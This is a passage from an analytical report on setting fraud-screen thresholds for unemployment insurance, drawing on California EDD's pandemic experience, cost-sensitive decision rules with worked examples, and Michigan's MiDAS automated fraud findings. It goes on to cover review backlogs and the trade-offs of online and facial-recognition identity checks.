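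EDD's published backlog also left out claimants whose accounts had been suspended. In January 2021 the department said it had almost cleared the 1.6 million late claims that the governor's strike team had identified the previous autumn. KQED pointed out that the 1.6 million did not include the 1.4 million suspended accounts, and that EDD still had more than 940,000 other claims to process.

The Legislative Analyst's Office also estimated, less firmly, how many workers EDD had wrongly denied during the pandemic. Its August 2022 report gave a rough estimate of "likely 1 million", and its presentation to legislators the following month gave an upper limit of "as many as 1 million". CalMatters' 2023 investigation gave 1 million as the minimum.

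The office's "best guess" was that improper denials kept $500 million to $1 billion a year from eligible workers before the pandemic. This range leaves out eligible workers who never applied. The federal audits can't confirm it because they put no dollar value on wrongful denials.

A 1998 federal pilot of the audits provides a rough check on the Legislative Analyst's range. It estimated that improper denials might cost workers over 3% of the regular benefits that states paid. EDD paid about $5 billion in 2019, so 3% would be $150 million. If California's denials are wrong two to three times as often as the national average, as they were in 2023, the loss might be $300 million to $450 million. The bottom of the range is therefore plausible, but $1 billion would mean that EDD wrongly withheld $1 for every $5 it paid.

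## Setting the threshold: error costs, base rates and worked examples

After estimating how often it makes each kind of error, an agency still has to decide how suspicious a claim must be before the screen flags it. The right threshold depends on the probability that the claim is fraudulent and on the harm each kind of error would do. Few agencies write down a figure for either harm, but any threshold they choose implies a ratio between the two.

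### The break-even probability

Suppose a claim has a probability p of being fraudulent. Let L be the loss from paying a fraudulent claim and D the harm of flagging a legitimate one. If the agency pays the claim, the expected loss is p × L. If it flags the claim, the expected harm is (1 − p) × D, because flagging does harm only when the claimant is honest. Flagging is the better choice when

(1 − p) × D < p × L,

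which rearranges to

p > D ÷ (D + L).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this rule. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) gives the simpler form used here, which assumes that correct decisions cost nothing and that each kind of mistake costs the same in every case.

Suppose L is $10,000. If a flag only delays an honest claimant's money and does $1,000 of harm, the threshold is 1,000 ÷ 11,000, or 9%. If a flag leads to a wrongful denial that does $5,000 of harm, the threshold is 5,000 ÷ 15,000, or 33%. An agency facing a claim with a 20% chance of being fraudulent should therefore delay it but not deny it. The expected cost is $2,000 for paying, $800 for delaying and $4,000 for denying.

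It can be right to stop a claim that is four times as likely to be honest as fraudulent, if paying a fraudulent claim loses much more than stopping an honest one. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. Refusing an honest customer costs the bank some goodwill, which Elkan valued at $20, while approving a fraudulent payment costs the whole amount. Elkan also assumed a $20 benefit from stopping a fraudster and a 2% profit on honest payments. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds roughly 15%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds roughly 4%.

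Flagging a claim also uses staff time, whether or not the claimant is honest. If each review costs r, the threshold becomes (D + r) ÷ (D + L). A $100 review would raise the 9% threshold to 10%.

### Putting figures on the two harms

EDD's figures suggest a range for L. To estimate how much fraud it had prevented in 2020, the department assumed that a typical claim would pay $282.39 a week for 16.1 weeks, plus the $600 federal supplement in a third of those weeks, for a total of about $7,800. The claims that EDD paid before it began to doubt the claimants' identities cost much more, averaging $17,400 across the almost 597,000 that the California State Auditor counted. A round figure of $10,000 is therefore reasonable for the months when the supplement was available. States recovered so little of the stolen money that subtracting recoveries would hardly change this figure.

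Without the supplement, EDD's typical claim would pay only about $4,500. A delay that costs $1,000 would then justify a threshold of 18% instead of 9%. L also shrinks as a claim gets older, because a hold can save only money the agency has not yet paid.

D is harder to estimate because nobody surveyed the people whose payments EDD stopped. Someone wrongly denied a typical claim loses at least the $4,500, so $5,000 is a cautious estimate. A delayed claimant eventually gets the money, but in the meantime may face late fees, take out expensive loans or lose a car. The $1,000 used here for delay is only an illustration. It would be too high for someone with savings and far too low for someone who was evicted.

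Elkan warned that analysts often measure different costs from different starting points and get contradictory figures. This mistake is easy to make with unemployment benefits because every payment moves money from a public fund to a person. An analyst could call a wrongful denial harmless because the fund keeps what the worker loses, but by the same reasoning a payment to an impostor would also be harmless. The figures above avoid this contradiction because they are based on the rule that money is well spent only if it reaches someone entitled to it.

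### Why average precision can mislead

The rule applies to each claim separately, so an agency considering a lower threshold should look only at the extra claims it would flag. The invented screen described earlier received 1,000 claims, of which 50 were fraudulent. Flagging every score above 80 caught 40 of the fraudulent claims and stopped 95 honest people. Lowering the threshold to 60 caught 45 and stopped 190. The table shows the total cost of both kinds of error when L is $10,000.

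| Policy | Cost if a flag does $1,000 of harm | Cost if a flag does $5,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|
| No screen | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Flag scores above 80 | $195,000 | $575,000 |
| Flag scores above 60 | $240,000 | $1,000,000 |

If a flag delays a claim, the screen is well worth having, but lowering the threshold to 60 makes things worse. Overall precision at 60 is still 19%, above the 9% break-even point, but only 5 of the 100 additional claims flagged are fraudulent, which is below it. If a flag leads to wrongful denials, the agency would do better to switch the screen off.

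EDD's identity rules did not produce scores, but the department could still have compared each rule's precision with the break-even probability. Richardson and Pahlka found that reviewers judged 0.44% of the people in identity cases to be impostors. With L at $10,000, a hold at that precision is justified only if it does less than $44 of harm to an honest claimant, which is hard to believe of a process that took at least three weeks. The result could change if many of the claimants who never replied were impostors.

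### The same screen at different base rates

Suppose a screen catches 90% of fraudulent claims and flags 5% of legitimate ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 claims when 12% are fraudulent and when 1% are.

| | 12% base rate | 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 1,200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 1,080 | 90 |
| Legitimate claims flagged | 440 | 495 |
| Precision | 71% | 15% |

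The screen works equally well in both cases and stops about the same number of honest people. Precision falls because there is much less fraud.

The 12% rate is close to the national average during the pandemic, since GAO's range amounts to 11% to 15% of benefits paid. The 1% rate is closer to that of regular UI in California, where the Legislative Analyst's Office thought fraudulent claims were probably less than 1% of the total. Official fraud estimates differ widely across California's programmes, and so would this screen's precision. The estimates are shares of dollars, which the table uses as a rough substitute for shares of claims.

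| Programme and estimate | Base rate | Precision of the same screen |
|---|---|---|
| Regular UI, Legislative Analyst's low estimate | 0.3% | 5% |
| Regular UI, EDD's figure for 2020 | 0.7% | 12% |
| Regular UI, the state's later estimate | 3.7% | 41% |
| All federal programmes, the state's later estimate | 12.8% | 73% |
| PUA, EDD's figure for 2020 | 24.4% | 85% |

The Legislative Analyst's Office reported that California paid $35 billion in state benefits and $146 billion in federal ones. Both fraud rates are shares of the state benefits: $100 million of suspected fraud gives 0.3%, and $1.3 billion gives 3.7%. The $1.3 billion includes people who never answered EDD's letters, while the $100 million leaves most of them out. Whether the screen's precision was 5% or 41% therefore depends mainly on how many of the people who didn't answer were impostors.

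The screen is 18 times as likely to flag a fraudulent claim as a legitimate one (90% ÷ 5%). With L at $10,000, delaying flagged payments does more good than harm once the base rate of fraud exceeds about 0.6%, and denying flagged claims does so once it exceeds 2.7%. The base rate in PUA was far above both levels, while the rate in regular UI may have been below both. After the supplement ended and L fell to about $4,500, the break-even base rate for delaying payments would have risen to 1.2%, above the usual rate of fraud in the regular programme.

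Ling and Sheng point out that base rates and costs are interchangeable. Doubling the number of fraudulent claims has the same effect on the best threshold as doubling the loss from each one or halving the harm of a false positive. An official who thinks the regular programme needs screening as strict as PUA's must therefore believe either that fraud there is much more common than the low estimates suggest or that each case does much more damage.

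Elkan also worked out how to convert a probability calculated at one base rate into the correct probability at another. Suppose an agency builds a scoring system from PUA claims when 12% of them are fraudulent, and the system gives a certain claim a 50% chance of fraud. If the agency then uses the system on regular claims, where the base rate is 1%, an identical claim has only a 6.9% chance of fraud. That is below the 9% threshold for a delay, so the agency should hold the claim in PUA but pay it in the regular programme.

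This conversion assumes that fraudulent claims look the same in both programmes and that legitimate claims do too. That is doubtful for UI because many honest PUA claimants had no employer to confirm their work, which would be unusual in the regular programme. The agency would get better probabilities by checking a sample of claims from each programme.

### The safeguard that EDD waived

The State Auditor reported that EDD's leaders waived the stop-payment alerts behind many identity holds from April to August 2020. They wanted to pay people faster early in the pandemic and believed that other safeguards would still stop the payments.

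They were mostly right about future payments but wrong about backdated ones. One claimant filed on 3 August and reported being unemployed since 2 February. EDD stopped payment that day, then waived the stop and paid almost $22,000 for the 26 weeks before the claim. A different safeguard blocked further payments, and EDD never managed to confirm who the claimant was.

| EDD's later finding | Claims | Amount paid | Average |
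|---|---|---|---|
| Could not confirm identity | Almost 77,000 | Over $1 billion | About $13,000 |
| Confirmed identity | 93,000 | $490 million | About $5,300 |

If EDD had kept the alerts, it would have delayed $490 million in payments to people who proved legitimate and saved up to $1 billion. Holding all the claims was therefore the right choice unless delaying a dollar owed to a legitimate claimant does more than about twice the harm of losing a dollar to fraud. For holding to be the wrong choice, the delay would have had to harm the average legitimate claimant by more than $10,750, about double the payment they were waiting for.

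A delay can do that much harm to someone who loses a home over a missed rent payment, but the average delay probably does less. Suppose a dollar matters three times as much to an unemployed person as to a typical taxpayer, and a delay destroys a fifth of its value to the claimant. Delaying a dollar then does 0.6 times the harm of losing one, well below the break-even ratio of 2. These weights are invented, but holding the claims would still be the better choice if either one were doubled.

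A bigger doubt is whether the $1 billion went to impostors, since the suspect group again included people who had simply not replied. The Legislative Analyst's Office noted that many workers had used up their benefits by the time EDD asked, so they had little to gain from answering. The State Auditor had done only limited testing of EDD's data and described its reliability as undetermined.

If 10% of the $1 billion went to honest people, the break-even ratio falls from 2 to 1.5. At 25% it is 1, and at 50% it is 0.5. Even these ratios are too favourable to holding the claims, because they leave out the chance that EDD would have disqualified the honest people who didn't reply instead of eventually paying them. If half of the money was legitimate and EDD would never have released it, a hold would have kept $500 million from impostors, but it would also have denied honest workers $500 million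 and delayed the $490 million. The hold would then have been unjustifiable to anyone who valued those workers' money as highly as the government's.

Suspect claims received about two and a half times as much as confirmed ones, and most of them were paid only for backdated weeks. This fits how impostors exploited backdating, although an honest person who had waited months to file would also have received a large first payment. EDD should have kept the alerts unless at least a quarter to a half of the suspect money was legitimate.

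EDD's leaders misunderstood how their own payment system worked. They did not make this calculation and decide to accept more fraud in return for speed. They could have discovered their mistake with a small trial, by waiving the alerts on a few hundred claims and checking what the system paid.

### Choosing between two address lists

In September 2020 EDD looked for addresses with an unusual number of claims under different names. One analysis found 26,000 suspicious addresses with more than 555,000 claims. Another found 10,000 addresses with 250,000 claims, including one address with more than 1,700. EDD stopped payment on the 250,000 claims and asked the claimants to verify their identities. It treated the longer list as information only.

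The State Auditor criticized EDD for leaving the other addresses alone and picked three of them to examine. One had more than 80 claims, and EDD had been unable to verify the claimants on more than 70. But its tools had missed 12 claims, on which EDD had paid over $300,000 by mid-December. Another address had more than 20 claims and raised similar concerns.

Most of the 10,000 addresses were also on the longer list, so the choice was roughly whether to hold another 305,000 claims at 16,000 addresses. With D at $1,000 and L at $10,000, holding them would have been right if more than 9%, or about 28,000, were fraudulent. If the holds had turned into wrongful denials at $5,000 each, at least a third, or about 102,000, would have had to be fraudulent.

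The address with 80 claims suggests a much higher rate than 9%, but three addresses are too few to represent 16,000, and the State Auditor may have chosen ones that looked especially bad. Other checks had already stopped most of the 80 claims, so blocking the address would have stopped only the 12 that were still active. Those 12 had received more than $25,000 each on average, so even a few such cases would have been expensive.

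EDD could have settled the matter by investigating a random sample of active claims from the extra addresses. Suppose it had checked 200 claims and found that 30, or 15%, were fraudulent. The 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 20%, which is enough to justify delaying claims but not denying them. A handful of staff could have checked that many claims in a few weeks.

The rule also assumes that D stays the same however many claims an agency flags. In September 2020, D would have risen, because staff had never processed more than 2,400 manual claims a day. At that speed, another 305,000 claims would have added 127 working days to the queue and made everyone in it wait longer. If a four-month wait does $4,000 of harm instead of $1,000, the threshold rises from 9% to 29%. EDD therefore had a reasonable case for holding only the shorter list in September, although the State Auditor's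 report does not suggest that EDD reasoned this way.

By December that case was weaker, because claimants could verify their identities online through ID.me. After the State Auditor raised concerns, EDD ran a new analysis and found more than 572,000 claims at over 30,000 addresses. It said it had stopped payment on some of them in mid-December, but it was still paying claims at two of the three addresses the auditor had picked.

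### The dispute over the weights

The people who oversee unemployment insurance disagree about how much each error matters. Jason Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, called pandemic unemployment fraud "the greatest theft of taxpayer dollars in American history". Smith and Senator Mike Crapo supported a bill to reward states for pursuing fraudsters. They also objected that the Department of Labor had used hundreds of millions of dollars from a $2 billion fund to promote equity.

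Inspectors general also focus on losses, as their job requires. The Department of Labor inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (DOL OIG, 2026) lists 191 convictions and more than $810 million in monetary results over six months, across all the department's programmes. The department's leaders share this focus, and FedScoop's *Acting Labor secretary eyes big budget boost for ID verification systems* (2026) reported a request to Congress for $25 million to reduce improper payments.

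The Legislative Analyst's Office thought California had overcorrected. It argued that EDD's lengthy reviews might prevent very little additional fraud in the regular programme while making benefits slow and difficult for legitimate claimants to get. It wanted the state to drop identity requirements that most flagged workers eventually satisfied.

NELP, the workers' rights group, makes a similar argument about identity checks, which most states extended to regular benefits after the surge in PUA fraud. It describes a worker whose birth certificate was rejected because it had "too many folds to be real". Another was turned away because the certificate was handwritten, although the worker's home state issued all its certificates by hand at the time. NELP argues that online checks are hardest on people with little credit history, limited English or no reliable internet access. An average value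 for D hides this, because the people a check is most likely to stop by mistake may also be those whom a delay would hurt most.

NELP recommends that states first assess the risk of each claim and then require identity checks only for the riskiest. This is the threshold rule without numerical values, and the congressional critics' arguments do not conflict with it.

Much of the dispute is about different programmes. Smith and Crapo were reacting to the pandemic programmes, where fraud was common enough to justify a strict screen even if D was high. The Legislative Analyst's Office and NELP were mainly concerned with regular benefits, where fraud was rare. Both positions can be correct, but they conflict when a state applies checks designed for PUA to its regular programme, as many states did. Which position is right then depends largely on how common fraud is now in the regular programme.

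Even if everyone accepted the same base rate, people would still disagree about how to weigh the two errors. Someone who thinks the government has a special duty not to enrich criminals will set L above the dollar amount, and someone who thinks it has a special duty to people who have just lost their income will do the same for D. Data cannot settle this disagreement, but an agency could publish the weights it uses so that legislators can debate them.

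### Why an agency may undercount the harm to honest claimants

The Legislative Analyst's Office traced EDD's priorities to how the programme is financed. California employers pay a state tax of 1.5% to 6.2% on the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, or $105 to $434 per worker. An employer's rate rises when former workers collect benefits, so a wrongful denial can save the employer money.

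EDD treats employers as partners in running the programme. It publishes a 100-page guide for them, *Managing Unemployment Insurance Costs*, and a training video on avoiding higher taxes. It also publishes an "Employer Bill of Rights", which explains how to dispute a claim, but no equivalent for workers.

California's benefit fund adds to the pressure. It has been in such poor condition that employers have paid under the highest tax schedule every year since 2004, and the state had to borrow from the federal government to keep paying benefits during the pandemic. If only the fund's balance counts, wrongly denying a $5,000 claim saves $5,000, so D is negative. Elkan showed that when a false positive costs less than a correct payment, the cheapest policy is to flag everybody. The law prevents an agency from doing that, but an official worried about the fund has a reason to flag more claims.

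Federal measures also give more weight to wrongful payments than to wrongful denials. The Department of Labor's score card for states sets a target of at most 10% for improper payments. The department's *UI Payment Integrity* explains that this rate is the sum of overpayments and underpayments. A wrongly denied worker receives no payment, so the error does not count towards the rate. The score card has no target for improper denials, although the department publishes their rates elsewhere. O'Rourke calculated from those rates that 9% to 19% of denials over ten years were improper.

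Suppose a state pays 1,000 claims of equal size, of which 130 are improper, a rate of 13%. A new rule then blocks 40 of the improper claims and 100 valid ones. The state now pays 860 claims, of which 90 are improper, so its rate falls to 10.5%. This looks like progress on the score card, even though the rule blocked more than twice as many valid claims as improper ones.

States have had good reason to lower the improper payment rate. The Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Benefit Payment Integrity* puts national overpayments at 12.65% and underpayments at 0.50% in the year to June 2025. The combined rate has exceeded 10% in every reporting year since 2021. The dollar figures, $4.6 billion overpaid and $179 million underpaid, leave out wrongful denials, which makes states appear to err almost entirely in claimants' favour.

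Other measures on the score card instead discourage holds. States are supposed to make at least 87% of first payments within 14 or 21 days, depending on their rules, and to decide at least 80% of disputed eligibility questions within 21 days. These targets reflect some of the harm of a hold, but they don't cover suspensions that begin after the first payment, like the one in December 2020.

It is uncertain how strongly these incentives affect decisions. The Legislative Analyst's Office inferred their influence from the programme's design and acknowledged that states face no penalty for missing the federal performance standards. Employers also finance benefits in other states, and all states are graded on the same score card, yet appeals judges overturn California's decisions more than twice as often as other states'. Something particular to California must explain the difference. Its weak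 fund may be part of the reason, since only three other states tax as little of each worker's wages, but EDD's old computers and complicated rules probably matter too.

PUA reversed the financial incentive because the federal government paid for all of it, so a fraudulent claim cost California's employers and benefit fund nothing. A state that considered only its own budget would have set L close to zero and paid quickly. This may partly explain why EDD was slow to tighten its checks on PUA, although Congress's decision not to require proof of employment would have left the programme exposed anyway.

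## Deciding what a flag does to a claim

The harm a false positive does depends on how the agency responds to the flag. In the earlier examples, a flag that only delayed payment was justified once the chance of fraud passed 9%, while one that led to a denial needed a 33% chance. An agency that responds mildly can therefore do more good than harm even with a mediocre screen, but a better screen can do great damage if every flag leads straight to a penalty.

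### Five possible responses

An agency can deny a flagged claim automatically, or hold payment until the claimant's documents arrive and staff have checked them, as EDD usually did. The Legislative Analyst's Office suggested two gentler responses. EDD could have notified the people it suspended in December 2020 and given them 30 days to prove their identity before stopping their payments. It could also have made provisional payments to claimants whose documents staff had not yet processed. The remaining option is an online identity check, in which software does most of the work that staff would otherwise do.

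An invented example makes the costs easier to compare. An agency flags 100 people who are each due $300 a week for another 12 weeks. Thirty are impostors. Of the 70 honest claimants, 56 can prove their identity and 14 never manage to, the same failure rate as in ID.me's first eight weeks in California. Claimants take a week to send documents, and staff take three more weeks to check them. Five impostors send forgeries, which staff detect, and another two pass the online check, which takes a week. Nobody appeals.

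| Response | Paid late to honest claimants | Never paid to honest claimants | Paid to impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic denial | $0 | $252,000 | $0 |
| Hold until staff check documents | $67,200 | $50,400 | $0 |
| Four weeks' notice before payment stops | $0 | $33,600 | $36,000 |
| Provisional payment once documents arrive | $16,800 | $50,400 | $4,500 |
| Online check, with payment held | $16,800 | $50,400 | $7,200 |

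A hold keeps all the money from impostors, as automatic denial does, but harms honest claimants much less. Choosing between a hold and a notice is harder because impostors collect $36,000 under the notice, while honest claimants avoid $16,800 in lost benefits and $67,200 in delayed ones. If a dollar wrongly withheld matters as much as a dollar lost to fraud, the notice is better whenever delaying a dollar does at least 29 cents of harm.

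Provisional payment looks cheap because few of these impostors send any documents. If all 30 sent forgeries, they would collect $27,000. But provisional payment works well when there is a backlog. If staff took 11 weeks to check documents instead of three, a hold would delay $201,600 in payments to honest claimants. Provisional payment would still delay only $16,800, though the five forgers would collect $16,500.

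The same reasoning applies to the December 2020 suspension, when a typical claimant went without roughly $2,300 over four weeks. Giving four weeks' notice would have avoided delaying about $1.4 billion in payments to the 600,000 people who later proved legitimate. But EDD would have paid up to $1.15 billion to the other 500,000 if they were all impostors, or about $150 million if only the 67,000 known or suspected cases were. Notice was therefore the better choice only if delaying a dollar did at least 83 cents of harm under the first assumption, or 11 cents under the second.

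Federal rules also restrict holds on payments to people already receiving benefits. According to the National Employment Law Project's *Identity Verification* (2023), a state must keep paying them while it checks their identity unless evidence gives it a reasonable basis to suspect fraud.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency went beyond denying claims and used a computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to accuse people of fraud, decide many of the cases and collect the penalties. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession, and that the state's auditor thought it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments. One contractor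 recommended automation to overcome the staff's reluctance to find people guilty of fraud.

That recommendation appears in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, issued in December 2020, which also describes how MiDAS worked. The system compared each claimant's benefits with the wages employers had reported for the quarter. If an employer had not broken the wages down by week, MiDAS spread them evenly over all 13 weeks. A worker who earned $6,500 in five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other eight would therefore appear to have earned $500 a week while on benefits.

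MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire about whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits. The question about entitlement had eight possible answers. If the claimant chose "I needed the money", or answered that someone else had filed the claim or reported for them, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud, even if the claimant had denied any intent. It did the same when a claimant failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post.

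Many people had little chance of replying. MiDAS could review claims up to six years old, so it sent letters to people who had stopped claiming long before. It kept sending letters to addresses where earlier ones had been undeliverable. Claimants who had opted for paperless contact got a generic email that told them to check their online account but didn't mention fraud.

After a finding of fraud, the claimant had to repay the benefits with interest of 1% a month. The penalty was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was below $500, and four times the overpayment otherwise. If the claimant did not pay, the agency could take their tax refunds and then their wages. Patti Jo Cahoo, who had not answered her questionnaire, faced a demand for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

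On a $1,000 overpayment, the penalty was $4,000. If D is that penalty and L is the overpayment, the threshold rule justifies a finding of fraud only when it is at least 80% likely to be correct. Even 80% may be too low, because the agency could ask for an innocent overpayment back without alleging fraud.

The state's own review found that MiDAS had fallen far short of 80%. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results for 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. The computer had decided 40,195 of these, and reviewers reversed 85% of its findings. It had passed the other 22,589 to an investigator, and reviewers reversed 44% of those. In total, reviewers reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%. The state promised more than $20.8 million in refunds. Including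 cases that people had appealed, the agency had accused 49,910 people of fraud.

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had finished 22,427 cases (FOX 17, *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions*, 2016). MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases in all (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016), so more than half were still unchecked. Carr and others later quoted 93% as the error rate for the whole period, but the final figure for findings made by computer is 85%.

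In most of the reversed cases, the claimant had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS had often correctly detected an overpayment, but its programming could not establish intent, which separates fraud from an honest mistake. In other cases there was no overpayment, because the worker had earned the wages in different weeks from the ones they claimed for. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* described records of a major fault in importing data into the $47 million system, which often led it to accuse people on incomplete information.

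The gap between the 85% and 44% error rates suggests that involving an investigator helped, but the agency did not assign cases at random, so the cases that reached investigators may have been stronger to begin with. And 44% is still a high error rate for decisions a person has examined. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, staff could decide cases using the same decision trees as the computer, in which case their involvement would have added little.

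It is also unclear how many findings involved no human. The state's review attributed 64% of the unappealed cases to the computer, while the agency estimated that only about 14.8% of findings were potentially "auto-adjudicated" in the sense some plaintiffs had used. Each case went through several stages, and staff could carry out any of them except producing the questionnaire, so the share depends on how many stages must be automatic for a case to count as automated. The plaintiffs in the 2020 case dropped their original claim that staff had hardly ever reviewed anything and argued instead that the reviews were cursory.

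There was less doubt about the default findings. Reviewers overturned every one that rested on a claimant's failure to reply.

The accusations did lasting damage. Carr describes people who lost their homes, went bankrupt or were still failing credit checks years later. In October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a class action alleging that the agency had seized people's property without due process (Michigan Attorney General, *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action*, 2022). A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). After waiting almost nine years, about 3,000 people shared the money, roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees.

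In another lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, Sutton (2023) instead ruled for two agency supervisors because Michigan had offered the four remaining plaintiffs several procedural protections before taking away any benefits. The ruling covered only those four people because the lower court had refused to let them represent everyone MiDAS had accused.

Michigan stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and required trained staff to review every potential case. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes an earlier settlement that made this change permanent. The agency also agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, and to delay collecting money while an appeal was pending.

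### When flags arrive faster than staff can clear them

Human review works only if staff can keep up with the flags. If an agency's screen flags 100 claims a day and its staff can review 80, the queue grows by 20 claims a day. After 100 working days it contains 2,000 claims, and a newly flagged claim waits 25 working days for a decision. If the agency then raises the threshold so that the screen flags only 70 claims a day, the queue shrinks by 10 a day and takes another 200 working days to clear.

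A growing backlog makes honest claimants wait longer for money if the agency stops payment during review, and lets fraud through if it keeps paying. At the lower threshold, staff who review 80 claims a day in order of arrival will find 24 fraudulent ones. Suppose the higher threshold drops mostly honest claims, leaving 27 fraudulent ones among the 70 it flags each day. Staff who start without a backlog can then review every flagged claim and find all 27. The lower threshold catches less fraud because honest claims take up too much of the reviewers' time.

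In California, payments continued while staff worked through matches between benefit claims and payroll records. The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021) counted more than 840,000 matches between March and November 2020, four times as many as in 2019. Staff had reviewed 113,000 of them, or 13%, and at that pace the rest would have taken almost five more years. At the end of November, staff were still handling paperwork that had arrived in August.

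EDD also produced a daily report of suspicious claims, and at first relied on two employees to review it and stop payments by hand. The auditor checked six of these reports from April to June 2020, and each listed more than 1,000 claims. Two people working eight hours would have had less than a minute for each claim. In late July EDD automated the stops, so suspicious claims were not paid while a report sat unread. Someone still had to verify the identities of the claimants whose payments EDD stopped.

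The other queue was for identity checks, and claimants in it went unpaid. EDD was sending about 40% of online applications to manual processing, far more than staff could handle. Each field office had an average of 450 pounds of unopened mail, some of which presumably contained the documents EDD was waiting for. Other claimants never received the request for documents. Richardson and Pahlka found 7,695 pending cases in which the claimant's address was too long for the database, so any letter would have come back as undeliverable.

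Claimants could not resolve these problems by phone, since fewer than 1% of callers reached anyone. EDD hired hundreds of people for a second helpline, which answered 167,443 calls in the first week of August. Richardson and Pahlka calculated that the helpline could have resolved at most 1.4% of them on the first call, because the new staff could do little except reset passwords. The number of answered calls was therefore a poor measure of whether blocked claimants got help.

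Hiring did not quickly increase the number of claims EDD could review either. EDD raised its identity verification staff from 20 in January 2020 to 460 in August, but 288 of them came from other jobs in the department. Experienced processors spent their time training recruits who could not yet process claims, and output fell on some key tasks. Recalculating a benefit took two to five times as long in July as in January.

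If an agency can't add reviewers in time, it has to send fewer claims to review. Richardson and Pahlka advised EDD to switch off its least useful identity rules, including the one triggered by a missing middle initial, until ID.me was ready. EDD thought it would be wrong to relax its checks when the number of applications suggested that fraud was rising. The strike team estimated that the delay sent hundreds of thousands more claims to manual processing in late August. EDD was probably right that fraud was rising, but that was a reason to use its reviewers on claims with stronger signs of fraud than a missing middle initial.

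In September EDD stopped accepting new claims for two weeks while it installed ID.me and worked on the backlog. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the backlog fell from 1.8 million claims to about 500,000 by mid-November, then rose above 800,000 by 13 January 2021. EDD said at least half of these needed more information from the claimant. More reviewers would not have cleared those claims unless some of the reviewers had phoned the claimants. Richardson and Pahlka had recommended these calls, and Colorado had already tried them.

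### Identity verification as a second check

An online identity check can take over much of the manual work. Richardson and Pahlka expected it to handle about 78% of the claims that EDD was sending to staff. At late August's volume, that would still have left about 5,400 claims a day, more than twice the most that staff had ever processed. They wanted EDD to automate enough other checks to cut that to 3,622 a day, which they thought EDD could manage.

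ID.me's check also seemed likely to stop more impostors because, unlike the old rules, it asked for evidence that the applicant was the person named on the form. KHSU's *State report asks for reforms* (2020) quoted David Chiu, a state legislator, who complained that EDD's old checks had failed against sophisticated criminals while blocking honest Californians.

In the most common online check, claimants upload a photo of an identity document and take a video selfie, and facial recognition software compares the two. EDD's list of reasons for failure suggests that ID.me also relied on credit and phone records. People with old phones, little credit history or a shared family phone plan would find these requirements harder to meet, even though none of those things suggests fraud.

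For this reason, a failed check is much stronger evidence of fraud when the claim already looked suspicious. Of the 100 flagged claimants in the first example, 58 pass the online check. Only two of those 58 (3%) are impostors, so the agency can safely pay the whole group. The other 42 fail, and 28 of them (67%) are impostors.

Suppose the agency gives the same check to 10,000 people in a programme where 1% of claims are fraudulent. About 93 impostors and 1,980 honest people fail, so fewer than 5% of those who fail are impostors.

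The federal rules are consistent with this reasoning. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 22-21, Change 2* (2023) calls document or biometric checks the strongest way to confirm identity. But because states have limited resources, it does not require them to check everyone this way. At a minimum, states must use cross-matches and data analysis to find the riskiest claims and decide which of those need this kind of check.

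Officials in several states credited online verification with stopping fraud. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Unemployment Fraud Task Force investigations bring 17 criminal cases* (2022) said that ID.me had "dramatically reduced" new fraud in 2021 and freed investigators to work on criminal cases, but it gave no figures. Some reduction is likely, since an impostor who had only a stolen name and Social Security number now had to get past the new check to file a claim.

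But comparing fraud before and after ID.me cannot show how much of the change ID.me caused. Congress tightened the rules for PUA just before 2021, which made the programme less attractive to impostors everywhere. The weekly supplement was also half what it had been in spring 2020. In California, EDD stopped backdating claims automatically only weeks before it introduced ID.me, so either change could have caused a fall in claims there.

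An agency can also exaggerate the effect if it counts everyone who abandons the check as an impostor. A harder check will then appear to stop more fraud, even if the extra people who give up are all honest. A state could have avoided both problems by sending a random half of new claims to ID.me for a few weeks, handling the rest as before, and then investigating a sample from each group. It would have learned how many impostors the check stopped and how many honest people it turned away.

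### Facial recognition and the alternatives to it

By 2023, 24 of 53 state agencies had hired contractors that used facial recognition, according to *ETA and States Need to Ensure the Use of Identity Verification* (2023), a memorandum the U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General sent that March to the department's Employment and Training Administration (ETA). Of those 24 agencies, 22 reported that the contractors had reduced improper payments. The inspector general worried that the technology might treat some groups of claimants unfairly.

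Most of the evidence came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that tests facial recognition software. The software can fail to match two photos of the same person, which blocks an honest claimant, or wrongly match photos of two different people, which lets an impostor through. NIST calls a failed match a false negative and a wrong match a false positive, but a fraud screen uses those terms the other way around. In 2019 NIST found that the rate of failed matches ranged from below 0.5% to above 10%, depending on the software. Out of 1,000 honest claimants, one product might block fewer than five and another more than 100.

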